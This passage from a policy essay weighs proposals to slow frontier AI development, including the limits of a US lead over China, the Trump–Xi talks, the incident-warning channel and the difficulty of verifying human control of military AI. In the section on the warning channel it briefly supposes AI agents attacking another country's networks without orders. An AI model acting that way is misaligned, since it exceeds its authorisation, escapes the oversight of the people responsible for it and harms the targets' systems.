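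Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If the leading company sets the speed limit, it can choose one that suits itself. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limit, though Amodei may still be right about the danger.

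### How long could America slow down alone?

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. American companies could try to gain this time by using up their lead over China.

If a leader slows down alone while its rival keeps to its normal pace, it can delay its own progress by no more than the length of its lead before it falls behind. Suppose China is seven months behind and American companies slow to half speed. China draws level after 14 months, when the American companies reach the point they would otherwise have reached seven months earlier. If they slow down less, their lead lasts longer, but the total delay by the time it runs out is still seven months.

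A year or two is longer than most estimates of China's lag. China might slow down too, since its companies learn from American products and papers. Amodei also wants to lengthen the lag by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and by protecting American models from theft and copying.

These measures make the second step of his plan safer for the United States but the third step harder to achieve. From Beijing's point of view, Americans are asking for a slower race while trying to stay ahead. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called it an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. To get China to agree, the United States would probably have to offer something such as more chips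 under inspection, which would shorten its lead.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Trump and Xi met at the White House in September, where Xi called for AI to stay under human control and Trump resisted curbs on it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The dialogue's name doesn't necessarily mean it will focus on AI that surpasses humans, because Trump's officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

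Bessent described the dialogue's aims in a November speech. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes him as saying the two countries expected to share good ways of testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings.

The warning channel could be valuable if one country's AI agents attacked the other's networks without orders. The first government to notice could call the other before anyone retaliated, although noticing might take days, as it did with Hugging Face. Neither the channel nor the exchange of testing methods would slow the race, but officials who had worked together on both would be better prepared to negotiate inspections.

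Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always keep a person involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement is an example of Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, since an inspector would have to look inside a country's military command system to find out whether a person had really made the decision.

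Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on the day of the meeting that the two sides still had to settle the details of even the incident channel. Neither government appears to have published an account of a formal session of the dialogue by the end of November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

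### Who would refuse?

The most immediate obstacle to a slowdown is US President Donald Trump. Alberto reports that Trump answered Amodei's proposal by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called superintelligence "almost completely good", though he said people had to be careful with it.

His government has still been willing to hold back particular models. Fortune reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities to be similar to those of the Anthropic models. The US government therefore has some power to slow companies down, but it has used that power over security and not to give safety researchers more time.

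Xi sounds more willing. In Shenzhen he asked for cooperation to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But a country that is behind has a reason to favour restraint whether or not it fears AI, so his words are weak evidence of what China would give up. An offer to let inspectors into its largest data centres would be stronger evidence. An American president would find it hard to accept that offer without opening American data centres in return.

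Opponents of any agreement also fear that honest countries would obey it while others cheated. A treaty without inspections could leave the more careful side worse off, because it would slow down and its rival might not. But the less scrupulous side already has an advantage without a treaty. Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers that were most optimistic or careless about risk to take the lead in an unregulated race. Inspections would at least give the more careful side a chance to find out what its rival is doing.

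American policy could change. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. That same month, Amodei set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A law could bind all the American companies at once, but it would probably take many months to pass and longer to enforce. Countries would then need more time to negotiate a treaty and train its inspectors. That may be quick enough if an intelligence explosion is several years away, but if it is one year away, only agreements that governments have already begun to prepare will be ready in time.
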